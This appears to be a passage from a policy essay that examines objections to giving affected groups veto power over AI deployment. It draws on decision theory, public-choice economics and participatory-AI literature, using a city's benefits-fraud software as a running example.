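Gadinis would rather have an independent board write a safety standard and outside auditors check whether companies follow it. He takes the idea from accounting. International accounting standards began in 1973 with a committee that the profession set up. In 2001 the founders' successors separated the standard-setters from the industry that paid them. In 2009 a group of public authorities gained a veto, but only over appointments to the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

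Accounting is an easier case, because a company that publishes misleading accounts can correct them, while nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A standard would also need a law or a contract behind it to stop a company that failed its audit from releasing a model. But the veto over appointments could suit affected groups. If organisations of patients, workers and benefit claimants could reject candidates for an AI standards board, companies would find it harder to fill the board with allies. Those organisations still couldn't stop the release of a model that met the standard.

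## What are the strongest objections to stakeholder vetoes?

A group that can block harmful AI systems can also block good ones. It can demand money in exchange for its approval, claim to speak for people who never chose it, or come under the influence of the company it is supposed to check. Most of these problems can be partly fixed, but fixing one often makes another worse.

### Good systems that never run

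*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies how many people should judge a project and how many of them should have to agree. Reviewers can accept bad projects or reject good ones, and each extra review uses resources.

Suppose companies propose 100 AI systems, of which 80 would do good and 20 would do harm. Each reviewer approves 90% of the good systems and 30% of the harmful ones, judges independently of the others, and can veto any system.

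| Reviewers with a veto | Good systems that run | Harmful systems that run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 |
| 1 | 72 | 6 |
| 2 | 65 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 58 | 0.5 |

The first veto stops 14 harmful systems and 8 good ones, so it is worth having even if the harm from a harmful system is only 0.6 times the benefit of a good one. Two more vetoes stop about 5.5 more harmful systems but nearly 14 more good ones, so adding both is worthwhile only if that ratio is above about 2.5. Most of the added benefit comes from the second veto, which is worthwhile above a ratio of 1.7. The third is worthwhile only above 5.1, so two vetoes are best at a ratio of three.

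The lost benefits are also hard to see. Chappidi and Singh point out that evidence about systems that never materialise is less likely to be published. If the fraud software would have paid 500 honest claimants a week sooner, none of them will know that the panel's refusal delayed their money, but a claimant whom the software wrongly rejects gets a letter. A panel will therefore hear more about its bad approvals than its bad refusals, which may make it too strict.

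A good reply is that the three reviewers could vote. If two of the three must approve a system, about 78 good systems and 4.3 harmful ones run. That is more good systems and fewer harmful ones than with a single reviewer who has a veto. The objection is therefore much stronger against several separate vetoes than against one panel that decides by majority.

These figures change if reviewers make the same mistakes. If the three always agreed, they would let through 72 good systems and 6 harmful ones, exactly as one reviewer would, and the extra reviews would only waste time. The result is worse if reviewers miss the same harms but reject good systems for unrelated reasons. Suppose all three miss the faults in four of the 20 harmful systems, and each approves two of the other 16. One reviewer with a veto would let through six harmful systems, and three would let through about four. The two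 extra vetoes would therefore stop only about two harmful systems while blocking nearly 14 good ones, which is worthwhile only if a harmful system does about seven times as much harm as a good system does good.

Reviewers could easily miss the same problems if they all relied on the deployer's own tests. Paying for one independent test might then prevent more harm than adding two vetoes.

The model treats a wrong refusal as a mistake, but a veto holder may understand a system perfectly and refuse it because it helps others but harms the holder. A hospital's translators might block software that would translate its leaflets into 40 languages because they would lose their jobs. Better information wouldn't change their minds, although compensation might.

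### When consent has a price

Paying the translators could be fair if the hospital and its patients gain more than the translators lose. Bargaining gets harder when many people can each refuse. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explain why in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*.

A person faces two costs under any rule for making group decisions. One is the harm the person expects from other people's decisions. It falls as more people have to agree, and reaches zero when everyone must, because the person can then block anything harmful. The other is the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rises as more people have to agree. The best rule for that person minimizes the sum of the two. According to *The Rule of Unanimity*, a rational person would always want everyone's consent if reaching agreement took no time or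 effort.

Agreement becomes especially hard to reach near unanimity. A group can ignore someone who demands too much only if it can decide without them. When everyone must agree, each person has what Buchanan and Tullock call "a monopoly of an essential resource", namely their consent.

For example, fraud software might save a city $1 million a year, and ten claimants' groups might each accept safeguards costing $20,000. The city could satisfy them all and keep $800,000. But if every group has a veto and asks for $150,000, the demands total $1.5 million and the deal collapses, although everyone could have gained. If the city needs consent from only eight of the ten, a group that asks for $150,000 may get nothing. But the city can then ignore two groups completely, and those may be the two the software hurts most.

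Some planning and land laws require 80% consent. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, describes towns where 20% of nearby property owners can block a zoning exception. A 2013 Indian law requires 80% of affected families to consent to some acquisitions of land for private companies, according to *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024).

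The two rules differ in how they treat silence. If 1,000 people are affected and 700 never reply, the zoning exception goes ahead unless 200 object, but the land acquisition fails because it needs 800 people to agree and at most 300 have. A city that copied the Indian rule for its fraud software would probably never get approval, since many claimants ignore official letters.

Buchanan and Tullock also think the rule should depend on the decision. People may reasonably insist on near-unanimity before a group changes their existing rights, but accept a less demanding rule for ordinary public services. This supports narrow triggers like those Sahoo and colleagues propose. A city could require claimants' consent for software that can stop their payments, but not for a chatbot that gives office hours.

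*The Costs of Decision-Making* also proposes splitting a big decision into small ones, so that people have less to gain by holding out. The city could first seek approval for simple renewals. If that stage saved only $100,000 a year, no group could get $150,000 a year for agreeing to it. But each approved stage becomes the starting point for the next negotiation, so claimants could reverse an early mistake only if permission expired.

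Deadlines limit delay, which can be long even when nobody objects, as the ethics boards showed, but there must be a rule for what happens when time runs out. If the software then goes ahead, the office gains by withholding information until the last day. If it stays off, the panel can block it without giving a reason, just by letting the deadline pass. The review period could start only when the panel has the full file, and an outside arbitrator could decide any case still open at the end. That would solve both problems, but the arbitrator, not the panel, would then make the final decision in those cases.

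A duty to give reasons would help a court strike down a refusal that has nothing to do with the software, but it wouldn't stop a panel that wants money from citing privacy instead. Appeals can correct wrong refusals, but they also give harmful systems another chance. In the screening example, if every refused company appealed to an equally accurate second reviewer, the number of good systems running would rise from 72 to 79 and harmful ones from 6 to 10. Allowing appeals only for new evidence or a clear error should keep more of the harmful ones out.

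No procedure can give everyone a veto over everything. Rae argues in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* that a universal right of consent is logically impossible. In the benefits office, some claimants might refuse to let software decide their claims, and others might refuse to wait four months for a human. The office can't respect both refusals. A veto over deployment protects the first group and leaves the second waiting, so lawmakers have to decide whose refusal counts.

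### Why should an unelected panel overrule a council?

If a city's voters want the fraud software and a claimants' panel refuses it, the panel has overruled everyone else, and most voters have no way to remove its members. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, doesn't discuss this case, but he makes a general argument against giving more people a direct say in more decisions about AI. He has five objections:

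- The demand for participation has weak grounds, because it doesn't answer a real need for legitimacy.
- It duplicates institutions that already exist.
- It takes a lot of resources, which leads to injustices.
- It is morally short-sighted, so the public may overlook some problems and create others.
- It is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that prompt it.

Himmelreich would prefer to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. In the benefits office, that might mean making the director answer to the council for the software's mistakes.

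One strong objection to stakeholder vetoes is that they require time and money. If serving on a panel takes 20 evenings a year, a retired claimant may manage it, but a single parent with two jobs probably can't. The panel would then give more power to claimants with more free time. Paying members and providing childcare would help, but that money could otherwise pay for more reviewers.

Some supporters of participation accept part of this objection. In *Power to the People?* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues argue that democratic institutions and laws should settle some questions, and that matters such as coercive law enforcement need stronger forms of legitimacy than participation can give. By that reasoning, an elected council, rather than a residents' panel, should have the final say on police cameras, as San Diego's council does.

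Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reply to sceptics in general. They identify eight plausible-sounding arguments against democratising AI that they consider misconceptions. They accept that democratisation may have drawbacks, and conclude only that people shouldn't dismiss it too early or for bad reasons.

A more specific reply is that elected officials often don't choose the software. If a purchasing manager picked it and the council never discussed it, a claimants' veto overrules the manager, who wasn't elected either, and doesn't repeat a decision the council already made. The council could also create the panel by ordinary local law and abolish it the same way, so the panel's authority would come from elected officials.

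That reply doesn't settle what should happen when the council itself wants the software. If a simple majority of councillors can overrule the panel, the panel can do little more than delay the decision. If they can't overrule it at all, Himmelreich's worry about legitimacy is serious. One compromise would be to require six of nine votes and published reasons for an override. San Diego's council needs six votes to override its mayor, so elected bodies already work under such rules.

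Himmelreich's last objection is the hardest to answer. If claimants suffer mainly because the benefit rules are harsh, blocking the software leaves the rules in place, and staff will apply them by hand. A veto can prevent new harm from the software, but claimants would still have to change the rules through ordinary politics.

### Who counts as affected?

Jauhar and colleagues borrow four criteria for identifying stakeholders from earlier research:

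- *power*, the ability to impose one's will on someone else;
- *legitimacy*, influence that seems justified even to the people it affects;
- *urgency*, how quickly others need to deal with the stakeholder's claims;
- *harm*, how badly the project could damage the stakeholder's interests.

Anyone who meets two or more of the criteria is an important stakeholder. One example is software that predicts whether defendants awaiting trial will commit crimes. Groups that can represent these defendants qualify because the defendants could be directly harmed and their claims are urgent. Judges qualify because they have the authority to make the final decision.

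The criteria are better for deciding whom to consult than for deciding who gets a veto. Claimants would qualify through harm and urgency, and the director through power and legitimacy. But the software's supplier might also qualify, through power if the office depends on its products and through harm if it could lose the contract. Power is a particularly bad reason to grant a veto, because people who can already impose their will need one least. Jauhar and colleagues admit that the classifications are subjective and suggest that legislation could define who counts as a stakeholder.

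A law could limit vetoes to people who each face more than a set level of harm. Suppose the fraud software saves a million taxpayers $5 each but wrongly costs 1,000 claimants $3,000 each. Both groups are affected, and the taxpayers' total gain of $5 million exceeds the claimants' total loss of $3 million. If the set level were the loss of a month's income, only the claimants would get a veto.

Taxpayers could object that a veto lets 1,000 claimants block a benefit to a million people. But the claimants could agree to the software on condition that the office finds and repays every wrongful refusal. Repayment would cost $3 million, which would leave taxpayers $2 million better off before the cost of finding the mistakes. If finding them cost more than $2 million, the software wouldn't have been worth having once the city counted the claimants' losses.

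### Election, lottery or organisations

Claimants don't all want the same thing. Those with simple cases might gain from faster decisions, while self-employed claimants with irregular incomes might lose. The choice of who speaks for them could therefore decide whether a system is vetoed.

Elected members can say that claimants chose them, and claimants can vote them out. Elections work best where voters know one another and the organisers have a complete list of voters, as in the workplaces that elect German works councils. If only 3,000 of a city's 100,000 claimants voted, a well-organised group of 1,501 could win every seat under a simple majority system. Even if everyone voted, self-employed claimants might not win any seats.

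Random selection brings in people who would never stand for election, and a company can't court members before anyone knows who they are. But a small panel can miss a small group. If 5% of claimants are self-employed, a random panel of 12 has a 54% chance of including none of them, and a panel of 30 still has a 21% chance. Reserving seats would solve this if the city knew in advance which groups the software might harm. Randomly chosen members also don't face re-election, so they have less reason to explain their decisions.

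The city also has to decide whom to draw from. *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* (Moats and Ganguly, 2024) criticises the unspoken assumptions of a programme in which OpenAI funded ten teams to design ways for the public to influence its AI. These include the assumptions that participants should be representative and should reach consensus. A representative sample of a whole city could fairly show what residents think about the software, but it might contain hardly any claimants and so do little to protect the people whose payments are at risk.

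Seats for organisations bring experience, lawyers and continuity. A charity can also speak for claimants who are afraid to identify themselves. But its leaders may have different priorities from the claimants, and whoever chooses the organisations can predict how they will vote. Jauhar and colleagues say that Indian consultations on AI have largely involved industry, officials and a few civil society participants, mostly legal researchers and technology academics. Organisation seats could easily go to the same people.

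For the benefits office, the best choice may be a paid panel chosen by lottery from claimants, with reserved seats for groups at particular risk. Charities could advise the panel and help it interpret the evidence, but wouldn't vote. In a workplace with a works council, a lottery would add little. None of these methods suits a general-purpose chatbot nearly as well, because nobody has a list of the people it might affect.

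### Can a lay panel judge the software?

Most claimants can't check a statistical test of 800 files. Jauhar and colleagues similarly argue that an ordinary user can't do much with an F1 score, a technical measure of how well software sorts cases, unless somebody explains it. They also warn that limited digital literacy in India could keep many people out of even a well-designed process.

The panel can leave the statistics to an independent statistician, though, who might find that the software refuses 4% of valid claims. Whether that rate is acceptable, when a refused claimant may miss a month's rent, is a value judgment. Claimants may also know things the statistician doesn't, such as why seasonal workers' bank statements look suspicious. *To democratize or not to democratize AI?* argues more broadly that local knowledge can make AI more effective and less harmful, but calls for care over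 who participates and what they decide.

Experts can also answer a political question as if it were a technical one. Since August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used software to score families reported to its child welfare hotline. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) quotes an ethics review that found "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure". Accuracy matters morally, since a better score could spare a family a needless investigation or protect a child. That is a good reason to choose one scoring tool over another, but it doesn't show that the county should score families at all.

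The objection is stronger for dangers that only specialists can assess. If two biologists disagree about whether a frontier model could help someone make a virus, a panel of patients can do little more than choose which of them to trust. Sharing the details could also be dangerous. A claimants' panel could manage with error rates and sample cases, but a panel judging a jailbreak might need the same information an attacker wants. Jauhar and colleagues point out that someone might join a participatory process to learn how to exploit a system, and they recommend vetting participants and limiting what they see.

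### Capture by the deployer or a rival

Companies have more reason to try to control people who hold a veto than people who only give advice. A company that wins over a veto panel gets permission to deploy and can then tell critics that the people affected agreed, whereas an advisory board could give it only a favourable quotation for its website. *Power to the People?* describes an older precedent, in which colonial rulers co-opted traditional forms of participation to claim legitimacy.

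A veto lets a panel decide whether to use AI at all. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) treats participatory projects that offer this choice as exceptions. But a deployer that writes all of the panel's background papers can still make refusal look unreasonable.

The deployer may also control the record. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* compares Allegheny County's official documents with 2019 research in which affected families took part. It finds no sign in the documents that the county had received, considered or rejected the families' input. The research appeared three years after the software's launch, so its absence from earlier documents proves little. Still, if nobody recorded the families' objections and the county's replies, outsiders can't tell whether families influenced the software, so a veto panel would need to publish its own record.

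Commercial rivals also have a motive to abuse a veto. A supplier that lost a $10 million contract could quietly fund a campaign against the winner's software. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that hostile actors might capture a veto.

The voting rule affects who benefits from capture. Suppose an outsider has an independent 10% chance of capturing each of the five organisations on a panel. If every organisation has its own veto, a rival needs to capture only one to block a deployment, and has a 41% chance of doing so. The deployer has to capture all five to prevent any veto, and has a one in 100,000 chance. If the panel decides by majority, each needs to capture three, and both have the same chance, which is below 1%.

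Majority voting therefore looks like the safest choice if both kinds of capture are a concern. It also reduces the problems of lost benefits and side payments. But it lets three organisations approve software that badly hurts the members of the other two. The calculation also fails if the five organisations aren't independent. One donor who funds all five could capture them all, so panel members should disclose their funding, and public money should pay for the panel.

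### Competition from places without vetoes

A veto in one place can't remove the pressure to compete. If one city refuses the fraud software and its neighbour installs it, the neighbour may save money and the supplier still has a customer. Similarly, a country that restrains its AI companies may lose business to one that doesn't, and the risky system may appear anyway. Sahoo and colleagues describe the same pressure among universities.

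The strength of this objection depends on whether the work can move. A benefits office has to serve the claimants in its own area, and another office can't take them away by using cheaper software. A translation company can move abroad. If a works council's veto costs it €400,000 a year and moving would cost €2 million, the company has a financial reason to move when it expects the veto to last more than five years. The translators would then lose their jobs despite the veto. Translators who know this will probably accept more automation than they want, so the threat of moving weakens their veto even if the company never leaves.

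Lawmakers can make a veto harder to avoid by applying it where people use a system rather than where a company builds it. The European Commission's power to withdraw a model from the EU works this way, since a foreign company can avoid it only by giving up European customers. A small city has much less leverage, because a supplier might stop selling there. Several cities could negotiate together, although each would then have less control over the decision.

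Germany's experience gives some reason to doubt that vetoes drive companies away. German works councils have had a say over monitoring technology for decades, and employers there still buy software. But this experience doesn't show how much more software they would have bought, or how many jobs they would have kept in Germany, without co-determination.

Competition is the strongest objection where the harm crosses borders. Claimants could keep a frontier model out of their benefits office, but they couldn't stop someone abroad from using it to hack the office's computers. Only an agreement between countries could block the model everywhere, and most such agreements would give the veto to governments rather than to the people at risk.
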